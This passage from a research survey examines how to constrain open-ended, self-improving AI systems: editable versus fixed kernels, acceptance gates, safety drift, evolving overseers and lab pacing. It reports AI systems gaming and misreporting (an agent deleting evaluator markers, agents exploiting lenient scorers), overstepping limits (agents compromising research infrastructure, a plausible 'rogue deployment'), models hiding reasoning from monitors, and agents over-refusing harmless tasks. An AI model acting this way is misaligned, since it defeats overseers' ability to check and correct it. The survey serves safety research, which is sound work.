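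Unlike an unplayable map, an unacceptable agent might cause harm, so designers who keep such agents for breeding must run them where they can do no damage and release only agents from the acceptable population. Rewarding failed agents for getting closer to passing also carries a risk that didn't arise with maps. The path check was exact, so only playable maps could pass. Safety tests are rarely exact, so a search that rewards progress towards passing one will also favour agents that merely avoid detection, like the Darwin Gödel Machine agent that deleted the markers its evaluator relied on. Rewarding failed agents for novelty instead reduces that pressure, but it is slower when acceptable variants are rare.

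### Neighbourhoods, budgets and written principles

Sheth and colleagues propose applying some of these ideas to open-ended agents. They cite SafeOpt and minimal criterion coevolution, and suggest keeping exploration within a distance $\epsilon$ of behaviour known to be safe. The measure of novelty would also account for how close a candidate comes to breaking a safety constraint. Where nobody can write a formula for novelty or risk, a language model could estimate them. The paper doesn't test these proposals.

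A search restricted to within $\epsilon$ of known safe behaviours stays near its starting points if the list of those behaviours is fixed. If every accepted candidate joins the list, a hundred steps can take the system up to $100\epsilon$ from anything people originally approved. SafeOpt also moves outwards in steps, but it measures how far each point is above the safety threshold before building on it. An agent's designers would need an equally reliable measurement of safety at each step.

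Sheth and colleagues also propose budgets that limit how much complexity or novelty each artifact may add to the previous one, partly so that people can keep up. Suppose an agent has 10,000 lines of code and may change 50 lines per version. It could still replace its entire program in 200 versions. It may also be able to make a redesign that needs 400 new lines, by adding them unused over eight versions and then switching over. But a gate that requires each version to beat the one before would reject the unused code, because it brings no gain. The budget and the gate together can therefore exclude a redesign that either alone would allow.

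A budget on lines changed treats a harmless 51-line change more strictly than a one-line change that removes a permission check. The budget gives reviewers more time to notice problems, but it doesn't separate dangerous changes from safe ones.

Written principles are meant to keep exploration within safe regions. In constitutional AI, a language model judges outputs against a list of rules in ordinary language, and Sheth and colleagues suggest using similar rules to limit an open-ended search. The rules can cover artifacts that nobody foresaw, because the model interprets the rules for each new case. Sheth and colleagues cite evidence that models can judge compliance effectively if they reason enough first, but concede that no set of rules will capture every unsafe behaviour.

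A long search gives such a judge many more chances to err than ordinary use does. If the judge passes one in every 1,000 harmful proposals and the search submits 10,000 harmful ones, about ten will get through. If the search then generates new proposals from those that pass, it will produce more like those ten. Mistaken rejections are harder to notice, because a harmless idea rejected for sounding dangerous never gets a test that could show its value.

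### Models of interestingness

Some filters are meant to save effort rather than prevent harm, but they restrict a search in a similar way. An agent in a rich environment can always find another task to learn, such as arranging the cutlery slightly differently. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) argue that formulas for novelty or learning progress can't reliably exclude such tasks, because an agent can satisfy them with trivial variations. They instead use a language model as a "model of interestingness", asking it which tasks people would find interesting given what the agent can already do.

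The researchers tested OMNI in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The agent had 15 tasks that they considered interesting, 90 boring variations such as collecting more wood, and 1,023 extremely difficult tasks. OMNI gave more weight to tasks on which the agent's success rate was changing, then multiplied the weight of every task that GPT-3 classified as boring by 0.001. If the agent were learning all the interesting and boring tasks equally fast, the boring ones would take up 86% of its practice without this reduction and 0.6% with it. OMNI outperformed random task selection and selection by learning progress alone, in Crafter and in two other simulated environments.

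This is good evidence that a language model can recognise near-duplicates, but much weaker evidence that it can recognise a valuable idea that looks odd, because the researchers had decided in advance which tasks were interesting and had made the boring ones by changing a number. OMNI's filter is formally a soft bias, since no task's weight falls to zero. But if the model mislabelled one of the 15 interesting tasks, the agent would practise it only about once in 14,000 attempts, under the same assumption of equal learning. The task could recover only if the model relabelled it as the agent's skills grew.

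*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) replaced the fixed list of tasks with tasks invented by a language model, which also writes the code for each task's simulated world and reward. A second check compares each task with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it if it isn't interestingly new. The archive includes tasks that the agent tried and failed. In principle, the system could write any environment that a computer can simulate, although the experiments used one physics simulator and a robot with six possible actions. The paper reports that the system kept proposing new tasks and adapted their difficulty to the agent. As the range of possible tasks becomes almost unlimited, the second check's standard for what counts as interesting becomes one of the main limits on the search.

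That taste comes from what people have written, which includes their mistakes about what is worth trying. A judge trained on mathematicians' writing, for example, might have rated the search for a counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture as unpromising. Designers could reserve a small share of the search for tasks that the judge rejects, and the results would also show how often those rejections are wrong.

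Sheth and colleagues warn that these judges may be misaligned with human values and may favour results that are new but misleading or repetitive. Interest is also a poor proxy for safety, because a new way to make a pathogen spread could score very highly.

### Choosing a constraint

| Constraint | What it excludes | What designers must know in advance | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt | Anything beyond the reach of a chain of safe tests | A safe starting point and how fast risk can change with distance | Misses good points beyond a gap, or tests unsafe ones if the assumptions are wrong |
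| Minimal criterion | Candidates that fail one test | The least that is acceptable | Stops progress if too strict, and misses harms the test doesn't cover |
| Two populations | Unacceptable variants from release, but not from the search | A reliable test and a secure place to run failures | Breeds variants that fool the test, or lets failures escape |
| Neighbourhood or budget | Large changes | A measure of size that tracks risk | Allows small dangerous changes, and large ones in many steps |
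| Written principles | Whatever the judge considers a violation | Rules that suit unforeseen cases | Misjudges cases, especially after many attempts |
| Model of interestingness | Ideas that seem dull or familiar | A judge whose taste suits the field | Rejects unpromising stepping stones and accepts interesting dangers |

Whether to confine exploration to safe regions depends mainly on when the harm would occur. If testing a candidate can itself injure someone, designers need a way to reject it beforehand, and they have to accept that the search will miss some good candidates. If a candidate is dangerous only after release, they can let the search pass through unacceptable versions in a sandbox or simulation.

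A simulation of the dial, for instance, would let the search test setting 6 without damage and discover that setting 12 is best. But Ecoffet and colleagues think many near-term risks of open-ended search will come from agents that work in simulation and fail unexpectedly in the real world. The operators would still need good evidence that the real machine is safe at setting 12 before they try it. The simulation can provide that evidence only if it is accurate beyond the gap, where they have no measurements to check it against.

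## Which parts must the system be unable to change?

A sandbox or a minimal criterion confines a search only while it is enforced. If a self-improving system can rewrite the code that enforces the limit, the limit lasts only as long as the system leaves that code unchanged.

### Rules inside a program that can rewrite itself

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, try to prove that no safety rule written inside a program that rewrites itself is permanent. They model a program that contains a complete description of its own code. In each round, the program simulates itself for a limited number of steps, an evaluator scores the simulation, and a modifier uses the score to write the next version. The evaluator and the modifier are also part of the code.

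Their Theorem A1 states that such a program can reach any other program through a finite series of rewrites, with every version before the last still able to rewrite itself. It can even replace the part that does the rewriting by storing the new part as inert data, handing control to it, and then overwriting the old one.

Corollary A1 applies this to safety. Any rule in the code can be changed by some series of rewrites. The evaluator could veto those changes, but another series of rewrites can change the evaluator. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang therefore call such protection "a policy, not a structural constraint" and conclude that a rule is permanent only if something outside the program enforces it.

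The theorem doesn't follow from their definitions. They define a step as whatever the program produces when it runs its own stored evaluator and modifier on its own code. Both are deterministic, so each program has exactly one successor and follows a single path, which can't lead to every other program. A program whose modifier returns the code unchanged reaches only itself. One whose modifier only increases a counter keeps its safety rule forever. The proof avoids this problem by choosing new modifiers freely, without showing that the original program would install them.

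Whether a rule survives depends on what the modifier and evaluator do, not on where the rule is in the code. If designers can prove that the modifier never changes the rule, the rule is safe where it is. They can rarely prove this when the modifier is a language model, which can write any text into any file it has access to. If each edit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of removing a rule and nothing checks for this, the rule has only about a 14% chance of surviving 2,000 edits. A rule that must hold whatever the model writes needs an enforcer that the model can't edit.

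That enforcer doesn't have to be a person. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang call human and institutional oversight a structural necessity and the only boundary available at present, but their corollary also allows for hardware or a separate runtime. Ordinary file permissions already stop one program from overwriting another. The theorem therefore isn't a reason to require a human veto, though there may be good reasons for one.

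### What guards the gate?

If a system may edit its acceptance gate, something has to check those edits. A second gate could check them, but edits to that gate would need checking too. No real system can run an endless chain of gates, so either the chain ends at a gate the system can't edit, or some gate checks its own replacement.

A gate that judges its own replacement can drift. Suppose it accepts any new gate that agrees with it on at least 99% of cases. After 50 replacements, the latest gate could disagree with the first on half of all cases. Comparing each new gate with the original prevents this, but the original must then stay fixed. The Red Queen Gödel Machine similarly tests every new evaluator on the same set of examples with known answers.

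Adding more automated gates doesn't produce a perfect one either, because a finite chain of them is itself one automated gate. If programs may run without limit, Rice's theorem rules out an automated gate that always reaches a decision and accepts every real improvement and nothing else. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) extends this result to gates that use randomness, and to a search that only has to find one improvement among many proposals.

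These results don't apply to a gate that consults a person, but a person may still judge badly. Whatever ends the regress will make mistakes, so designers have reason to choose something small enough to inspect and easy for them to repair.

### A kernel outside the editable code

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent with this kind of fixed component. The editable part, called the genome, holds prompts, tools, skills, a playbook of lessons and the instructions for the meta agent. The fixed part, called the kernel, includes the scorers, the acceptance gate, the archive and the spending limits. Anything the agent might have good reason to change belongs in the genome, unless changing it would let the agent alter its own grade.

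The agents that look for solutions work for up to about an hour in a fresh sandbox, which doesn't contain the kernel's code or any hidden test data. The kernel then scores each solution in a separate sandbox and keeps its own record of the tools the agent used. Agents see only a public score. If a task has hidden data, a private score decides the result.

The kernel also limits spending and changes to the genome. Each limit could hold back something useful.

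| Limit | What it may hold back |
|---|---|
| An edit may change at most 12 files, all in the genome | Redesigns that need many changes at once |
| Scores may not fall by more than 0.03, on either the tasks used for development or a separate set | Stepping stones that score much worse |
| Costs may not exceed 1.5 times those of the current version | Better methods that need more computation |
| A gain of more than 0.3 waits for human review | Large real gains, until someone approves them |
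| A run ends once it has spent a set amount, \$4 by default | Long investigations |

The review rule treats a very large gain as a warning, since a faulty test may be more likely than a breakthrough. The limits on scores and costs allow the same gradual decline as TRUST's tolerance for small losses. If each accepted version becomes the standard for the next, ten edits could lower a score by 0.3, and five edits could multiply the cost by 7.6.

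Over six days in October 2026, the system worked on 14 problems for about \$180 and improved on the best published results for four open problems in quantum information. For one of these, it wrote a seven-qubit state as an exact combination of ten simpler states, where the best previous method needed 12. In a later project, it redesigned part of a chip and cut the simulated energy per operation from 578.9 to 128.8 femtojoules.

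These results show that agents can make discoveries without any control over their own grading. They provide almost no evidence about self-modification, because all of them came from the original genome. Only one revised genome reached the gate. It scored 0.944 on the development tasks, against 0.927 for the original, and both scored 1.000 on the separate set. The gate rejected the revised genome because it cost 2.02 times as much as the original. Nobody has yet tested whether the kernel can contain a system that has rewritten itself many times.

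The kernel prevented agents from editing the scorers, but agents still exploited lenient scorers four times, usually within a single round. In one task, the scorer failed to count some of a model's parameters. In another, a formula for partial credit ranked an unconfirmed result above a confirmed one. Ganesan reports that two of the verifiers remained exploitable for a full round before the repair. In two of the four cases, the agents had described the loophole in their own reports before Ganesan noticed it in the scores, so reading those reports is an easy safeguard. Ganesan saw no attempt to escape the sandbox or read hidden data, but didn't check the logs systematically.

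### When rejection and rollback aren't enough

The Infinity Machine keeps every version of its genome so that its operator can return to an earlier one, but an earlier version may no longer be safe. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly optimise small permission-checking programs, then changed how the permissions worked. In 22 of 48 histories, the system kept selecting an unsafe program because it still ranked programs by their old scores, even though its archive contained a correct one. An earlier version is therefore safe to restore only if it passes the current tests.

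Rejecting bad proposals can also leave a bad program running. If the current version has failed its tests and every proposed replacement fails too, many gates keep the current version. The fixed part of the system needs a rule for this case. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested a rule that returns to an earlier version that passes the current tests, or pauses if there is none. In their main experiment, the systems with this rule ended with fully correct programs that still cut running costs by more than 43% on average, not counting testing.

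### Editing, search and admission

*Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) separates three decisions: what a system may edit, how it searches for edits, and which edits it accepts. "Harness" here means the scaffold around a fixed language model.

The editable parts may include text that a fixed program interprets, such as instructions and stored memories. They may also include executable code, from a single tool to the control logic of the whole agent. Wei and colleagues exclude the final assessment from the editable parts, including the records that determine the result. The Darwin Gödel Machine agent that deleted its log markers shows why those records need protection.

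A search can stay close to the current version, branch from an archive or balance several goals. None of these choices determines which version goes into use.

For admission, Wei and colleagues give a rule that depends on fresh test tasks. In each of $T$ rounds, the system settles on at most $K$ candidates before anyone draws the $m$ tasks that will test them. The gate admits a candidate only if its measured improvement over the current version is greater than

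$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(KT/\delta)}{m}}.$$

Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every change admitted during the whole run is a real improvement on tasks of that kind. For five candidates in each of 20 rounds and $\delta=5\%$, the required improvement is 17.4 percentage points with 500 tasks per round and 3.9 points with 10,000. If the evaluator may misjudge each version by up to $\eta$, the required improvement increases by $2\eta$.

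Unlike the Two-Gate rule, this rule does not cap the learner's capacity, but it needs new tasks in every round, for a total of 200,000 over the run in the second case. Designers can therefore be strict about which changes they admit without restricting what the system edits or how it searches.

The Infinity Machine also restricts the search. The strategies that its agents receive, such as "conservative" or "aggressive rewrite", are outside the genome. In the first session on the seven-qubit problem, the system found nothing new. Two of the six agents didn't search, one of them because its strategy suggested polishing a solution that already matched the record. Ganesan then replaced the strategies by hand, and in the next session the system found the ten-state solution. Ganesan had also given the agents updated notes, so the new strategies may not fully explain the result. But the strategies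 don't affect how the kernel grades a solution, so there was little safety reason to keep them fixed. Ganesan now plans to let the meta agent propose new ones through the gate.

### What limits on permissions cost

Restoring an earlier version of a program doesn't undo a payment or repair a damaged robot. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend giving each part of a system only the access it needs, and only for a limited time. An agent that creates a new tool shouldn't gain new authority with it.

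Such limits can also deprive an agent of useful feedback. In the Infinity Machine's first fully autonomous run, one agent chose a problem about error-correcting codes and cited a record of 215 codewords. A second agent, which had internet access, found a public code with 223. Ganesan notes that without this check, the system would have reported a known result as a discovery. Neither agent had permission to publish. Designers can therefore supply some feedback without letting a system take consequential actions.

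Some feedback comes only from real experiments, and designers may want to limit how many a system can run. In *Janus* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026), a language model writes and revises cheap programs that predict the results of expensive tests. The system uses the predictions to choose which candidates to test, but accepts a candidate only on the result of a real test. Across five design tasks, it needed 59.1% fewer real tests on average to reach 99% of the final improvement achieved by a comparable system without the predictors. The aim was to save money, but the same arrangement could reduce the number of risky experiments, without making each remaining one less dangerous.

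### The fixed evaluator as a bias

Fixing the evaluator restricts discovery differently, because it determines which results count as progress. The first version of the Infinity Machine's chip task gave its maximum score to any design that used 289 femtojoules per operation or less. Two agents reached that score in the first round, after which a better design could not score higher, and a later agent returned its starting design unchanged. Ganesan lowered the threshold for the maximum score to 100 femtojoules, and the search reduced energy use from 274.9 to 128.8 femtojoules per operation. The agents also had better notes by then, but the old scale would have given both designs the same score.

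A fixed evaluator can also steer a search toward worse results. In another autonomous run, the task was to sort 31 inputs with as few comparisons as possible, and the record was 180. The agent that wrote the task accidentally reversed the scoring scale. A network with 186 comparisons scored 1.0, the record scored 0.455, and a new record of 179 would have scored 0.364. The kernel's checks missed the error. No agent found a network with 179 comparisons, but if one had, the system would have treated it as worse than the record and left it out of the report.

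A system can get worse while its score rises, even when the scoring code has no errors. Applied to 20 tasks with a time limit, an example from Moser and colleagues starts with a program that solves all 20 correctly but too slowly, so it scores 0. Each new version solves one more task within the limit and gets one more task wrong. After ten versions, the score has risen to 10, but the number of tasks the program can solve given enough time has fallen from 20 to 10. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

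The risk is greater when the fixed evaluator is a substitute for the real test. Liu and colleagues trained a model to predict the brightness of a fluorescent protein from variants close to the natural one, then used it to guide a wider search. As the search moved away from those variants, the predicted score rose to about 5.6 while the measured brightness fell to about 2.9. So it is safer to fix the real measurement and let the predictor change than to freeze the predictor.

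Changing the tasks can also weaken the bias while the final test stays the same. Iacob and colleagues tried this on the robot task from the Hyperagents experiments, where agents practise on walking and the test favours jumping. Three of five searches produced a jumping robot when the walking task never changed, compared with all five when the researchers put increasingly large obstacles in the robot's path. With so few runs, the difference could be chance, but the average score on the jumping test also rose, from 0.306 to 0.365.

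### A small fixed core or a large one?

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* finds that the rules for proposing, selecting and evaluating changes remain largely fixed in systems that search for better programs and workflows. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) offers one reason to prefer a large fixed core. Self-modification runs into diminishing returns if the set of changes a system can reach stays the same and quality has an upper limit, but keeping that set from expanding matters because runaway improvement may otherwise follow. Knowing that the model's weights are frozen isn't enough to tell whether the set is expanding, because an agent can expand it by writing new tools. A large fixed core can therefore make a system more predictable, but partly because the system runs out of discoveries sooner.

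A large core also contains more human mistakes that the system can't correct. The chip evaluator needed four repairs before Ganesan could trust its scores. In another task, two agents were given a checking program that crashed, and they could only work around the fault and report it.

The Red Queen Gödel Machine has a smaller unchangeable core, since it can replace its learned evaluators. On the Polyglot programming benchmark, it scored 71.7%, compared with 69.9% for a version with frozen evaluators, and used fewer tokens. The gain in score is small, so designers may lose little performance by keeping the evaluator fixed on tasks that already have good tests.

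The contents of the protected core matter more than its size. The strongest candidates are the final scoring and its records, the acceptance gate, the permissions and spending limits, and the rule for what runs when every version fails. If the system can edit any of these, it can undo the others or hide that it has done so. The case for protecting search strategies, parent selection and provisional critics is much weaker, because a bad choice there wastes effort but the resulting version still has to pass the gate. The designers need a way to change the core, since every repair to the Infinity Machine's scorers came from a person outside the loop.

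## Can safeguards change as the system changes?

A safeguard that the system can't edit may still fail if its assumptions no longer hold. Designers can update it, but a safeguard that learns from the system may come to allow whatever the system turns into.

### Why a safety test expires

Sheth and colleagues treat safety as a property of everything a system will go on to produce, which a single test can't settle. Let $h(A)$ be the harm that an artifact $A$ would cause, and let $M_t$ stand for what an observer has learned by time $t$. The observer's estimate of the risk from a later artifact $A_{t'}$ is

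$$R_t(A_{t'}) = \mathbb{E}[h(A_{t'}) \mid M_t].$$

The artifact is acceptable if this estimate is no higher than a threshold $\epsilon$. Certification fails if

$$\exists\, t<t'<t^*:\quad R_t(A_{t'})\le\epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad R_t(A_{t^*})>\epsilon.$$

For example, suppose harm is the number of private records an office agent leaks, and the threshold is 1. Reviewers think the next version has a 1% chance of leaking ten records, so its estimated harm is 0.1 and it passes. They expect a later version to have access to the whole customer database and a 1% chance of leaking 5,000 records. Its estimated harm is 50, so it fails, and the earlier version's pass is no reason to approve it.

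Both estimates use what the observer knows at time $t$, so the formula covers only risks that the observer can already foresee. Risks that the observer underestimates are more dangerous. The formula also fits any system that produces an acceptable artifact and later a risky one. It defines expiry, but doesn't show that tests expire faster for open-ended systems than for others.

A test result can also stop being valid when conditions change. In the permission-checking experiments by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, language models rewrote small programs to use less computation. One rewritten program stored each permission decision and checked again only when the user's access token changed version. It passed every initial test. The researchers then introduced delegated permissions, which someone could withdraw without changing the token. Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised, 22 became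 unsafe, while the slower original programs stayed correct. None of the initial tests could have revealed the problem. A safety certificate should therefore record the rules and conditions it depends on, so that designers know when to test again.

### Evidence of drift

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents become less safe while they improve at ordinary tasks. One coding agent worked on software problems for three rounds and stored advice to itself in memory. Its weights never changed, but its refusal rate for harmful programming requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. In another experiment, a search procedure spent 20 rounds improving an agent's workflow. The search settled on a harmless-looking workflow that generated three answers and combined them. The combining step could favour the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request was sometimes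 the most harmful one.

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models memories collected only from harmless tasks. All seven then carried out harmful requests more often on all three tests. The table shows some results from both papers.

| What changed | Type of harmful request | Model | Carried out before | Carried out after |
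|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Programming | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Workflow | Programming | Qwen2.5-72B | 54.4% | 83.1% |
| Memory | Web browsing | GPT-4o | 37.0% | 50.0% |
| Memory | Web browsing | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17.0% | 23.0% |
| Memory | Simulated household | GPT-4o | 21.2% | 29.0% |
| Memory | Simulated household | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 30.1% | 39.0% |

Longer prompts alone don't explain the rise. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, GPT-4o carried out 38% of the harmful web requests, compared with 51% when its memory grew during use. The memories described how to complete tasks but not when to refuse them. However, some of the agents' earlier safety came from their inability to finish tasks. In 18% to 39% of the household cases that turned unsafe, depending on the model, the memory had mainly corrected formatting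 errors in the output that had previously stopped the agent from finishing.

Drift can be gradual or sudden. Models trained on tasks they had invented became steadily less safe over 200 steps. A customer-service agent with a growing memory stayed stable for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had learned to associate refunds with good ratings, and its safety collapsed. Shao and colleagues tested the agent every ten rounds. If they had tested it only every hundred, the collapse could have gone unnoticed for another 40 rounds.

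*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared self-evolving personal assistants with copies that couldn't change. The assistants first did ordinary tasks, during which they could revise their instructions, memory procedures or tools, and then took safety tests. The evolved assistants failed 316 of 720 tests. The copies failed none, largely because the researchers had searched for tests that the copies would pass. Across all the candidate tests generated in that search, the evolved assistants failed 32% and the copies 24%. Even this gap may be larger than in ordinary use, since the search was designed to find cases where the two differed.

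The evolved agents also completed more of the tasks in the 720 tests, 47.2% against 35.7%, so a designer who forbade self-modification would lose that improvement. Changes to tools and skills led to the most safety failures. In one case, a tool hid private details only if the agent requested it.

### Will these systems correct themselves?

The agents that Zhao and colleagues tested showed no sign of regulating themselves. Their rate of harmful actions rose early, stayed high, and continued to rise in runs of more than 800 steps. But they learned only from harmless tasks and had no feedback about harm, so the result shows only that safety doesn't return by itself.

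The permission-checking programs had better feedback. Once the researchers supplied the new rules and tests, the language models repaired the unsafe programs within one generation through ordinary editing. But they depended on people to point out the problem.

A society of agents might generate some of this feedback internally, because agents that harm one another have a reason to change. Harming people outside the group gives them no such reason unless someone reports the harm and the system has to respond.

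### Overseers that evolve with the system

Sheth and colleagues propose overseers that evolve alongside the main system, learn to judge new kinds of artifact and adjust their thresholds as the search proceeds. This could help discovery, because an overseer that has learned to assess an unfamiliar design doesn't have to reject it as a precaution.

An overseer that takes its standard from recent artifacts can gradually come to accept much greater risk. Suppose it raises an alarm when an artifact is more than twice as risky as the average of the previous hundred. If risk grows by 0.5% with each artifact, every new one is only about 1.27 times as risky as that average, so the overseer never raises an alarm. After 1,000 artifacts, the risk is nearly 150 times its original level.

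A fixed set of examples with known answers, like the one in the Red Queen Gödel Machine, provides a stable reference point as the system changes. People still need to add examples, because the original set covers only the harms they knew about when they made it.

In a layered arrangement, lightweight monitors screen everything and pass suspicious cases to more careful reviewers. If the monitors don't flag a new kind of flaw, the reviewers never see it. Also sending reviewers a random sample of all artifacts makes this less likely. If 100 of 10,000 artifacts have the new flaw, reviewers who check a random 1% have a 63% chance of seeing at least one flawed artifact, and those who check 3% have a 95% chance.

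Many overseers also rely on reading a model's written reasoning. Das and colleagues built a monitor that caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs from one model and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harm when agents had changed their instructions or memory procedures, but only 55% when they had changed their tools, where the reasoning could look harmless even though the tool's code caused the harm.

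This kind of monitoring works best if training never rewards or penalises the reasoning itself, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything there. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) reports that the company can rely on it less and less. Reasoning is now mixed with messages and tool use that training has to supervise. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing their reasoning down. An overseer can therefore become less effective even if its standards never change.

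### Repeating alignment training

Another approach is to repeat safety training as the system develops. When Shao and colleagues tried this on a model that had trained itself, the share of safe responses rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. A simpler remedy for the coding agent was to tell it to treat memories as references, not rules. This cut the share of harmful requests it carried out from 20.6% to 13.1%, still well above its original rate of 0.6%.

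Stronger corrections can prevent some discoveries. When Zhao and colleagues' agents also stored memories of refusing harmful tasks, they became safer but began to refuse harmless tasks.

Human judgements or written principles are supposed to anchor this training. Pachocki notes that AI systems usually do the grading, and that the results depend heavily on which situations the training covers. In a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face, the agents followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions outside the scope of their task, contrary to values they had learned in other settings.

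If the grader is an earlier version of the same model, retraining can pass on the grader's mistakes. Human judgement can shift too. Sheth and colleagues warn that people may adapt their preferences to what a system produces. Designers could check for this by asking new reviewers to judge some old cases again.

The success of a repair also depends on which version it starts from. Zhang, Wang and colleagues took 42 programs that had become unsafe and let language models try to fix them for six generations. At the end, 14 were still unsafe when the models edited the current program, compared with one when they edited the original correct program. The difference varied between models and was largest for Qwen3 Coder. The original is a reliable starting point, but returning to it discards the improvements made since, some of which may have been worth keeping.

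### Tests that get harder

A test becomes less informative once every new version passes it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in January that even its updated task set had relatively few tasks the latest models couldn't complete. A safety argument that depends on a model being unable to do something needs tests hard enough to show where the model fails.

Sheth and colleagues suggest benchmarks that grow with the system. But if designers adjust the difficulty so that each version passes 80% of the tasks, the score will stay at 80% however the system changes. To measure change, they have to run new versions on the old tests and old versions on the new ones. They also need to keep the requirement fixed (for example, that no agent may act without permission) while they look for harder ways to test it.

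New tests have gaps too. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues rescored their archives on updated tests and continued the search, all 48 histories ended with a program that passed those tests. Three of the 48 programs still took unauthorised actions when the researchers combined events in ways the tests didn't include. A system that helps write its own tests may also favour the kinds it already passes.

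### Open-ended search for failures

An open-ended search can look for such gaps automatically. Rainbow Teaming keeps an archive of prompts sorted by features such as the type of harm and the style of attack. A language model alters an existing prompt to create a new one, which replaces the archived prompt with the same features if a judge finds that it produces a more harmful response. Weak prompts can serve as stepping stones to stronger ones. According to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Meta's Llama 3 models benefited from this method in both safety testing and training.

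Rainbow Teaming tests a model at one point in time. SEABench extends the idea to agents that change, by searching for sequences of ordinary tasks that lead an agent to adopt a harmful habit. For each sequence, the researchers drafted 12 ordinary tasks and 12 safety tests, kept five of each, and let a language model revise each one up to five times. SEABench comes closer to testing the whole process of change, as Sheth and colleagues want, rather than just one version.

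The anchors are the list of features and the judge's idea of harm. A search organised around known types of harm may miss new ones. The judge can also share the weaknesses of the system it tests. SEABench used Kimi K2.5 both as its judge and as one of the three models it tested. If the system and the judge come from the same model family and improve together, they may develop the same blind spots.

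When such a search stops finding failures, the system may have become safer, or the search may have become worse at finding them. Designers can tell the difference by planting known flaws and checking whether the search detects them. Outsiders can also probe the safeguards directly, as METR has done with the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their own agents.

### Pacing a whole laboratory

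A laboratory whose models help build their successors is a self-improving system with people still in the loop. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. People still chose the research priorities. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI's policy statement, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), says fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening today.

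Pachocki argues that the scaling of AI systems "has to be constrained by our confidence in safety". A laboratory would then slow down when its evidence of safety was weak and speed up as that evidence improved, which would make the pace of development an adaptive safeguard. OpenAI now requires an alignment evaluation before it uses its Astra model more widely inside the company, so the evaluation happens before most staff can use the model to help build the next one.

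Confidence is a poor basis for safeguards if the laboratory alone decides how much it has. Pachocki says OpenAI pursues self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier, but that greatly accelerating research may not be the right collective choice. A company in that position has a strong incentive to find its own evidence convincing. Pachocki therefore wants mandatory safety standards enforced by outside auditors, governments or international bodies, and hopes that laboratories will slow down voluntarily until those standards exist.

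OpenAI has already slowed some of its work. In July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In August it restricted Astra further because of evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the workloads it analysed. Other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power, which implies that total use fell by only about 2%. The restriction may well have reduced the risk from Astra, but it hardly reduced training and experimentation overall, so limits on one model are not enough to slow a whole laboratory.

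Pacing also requires a reliable measure of what the models contribute. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge how often agents succeeded at its researchers' tasks, and found that success rates generally rose between January and July 2026. If the company updates the classifier along with its models, some of the apparent change could come from the classifier.

In a May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a survey about model use, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size and question framing. METR also thought the argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

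Access for outside evaluators can provide a better reference point. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without people knowing, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

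Outside assessments also go out of date. In its January update, METR estimated that the length of tasks models can complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, the newest models could handle tasks about 2.6 times as long at the end of a six-month review as at the start. METR has since found that the capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

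## How is continuing novelty measured?

To show that a safeguard limits exploration, researchers have to measure exploration with and without it. Benchmark scores are not enough, because a system can raise its score by refining one old idea and can also discover new things that score badly. Researchers in artificial life have worked on better measures since the early 1990s.

### Counting what survives

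Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, treat an evolving system as a population of components, such as genotypes (distinct genetic codes) or families of species. A counter $a_i(t)$ records how long component $i$ has survived by time $t$. The researchers calculate three statistics:

$$D=\#\{i:a_i>0\},\qquad \bar A_{\text{cum}}=\frac{1}{D}\sum_i a_i,\qquad A_{\text{new}}=\frac{1}{D}\sum_{a_0\le a_i\le a_1}a_i.$$

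$D$ is the number of components alive, and $\bar A_{\text{cum}}$ is their average age. $A_{\text{new}}$ is also a sum of ages divided by $D$, but the sum includes only components that have just lasted long enough to suggest that they are useful, as defined by a narrow range of ages. If four genotypes are 1, 2, 6 and 11 steps old and the range is 5 to 7, then $D=4$, $\bar A_{\text{cum}}=5$ and $A_{\text{new}}=6/4=1.5$.

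The researchers choose the range by running a "neutral shadow" of the system, which copies the timing of every birth and death but picks at random which individuals reproduce and which die. If a component lasts longer than is typical in the shadow, its survival is probably not due to luck alone.

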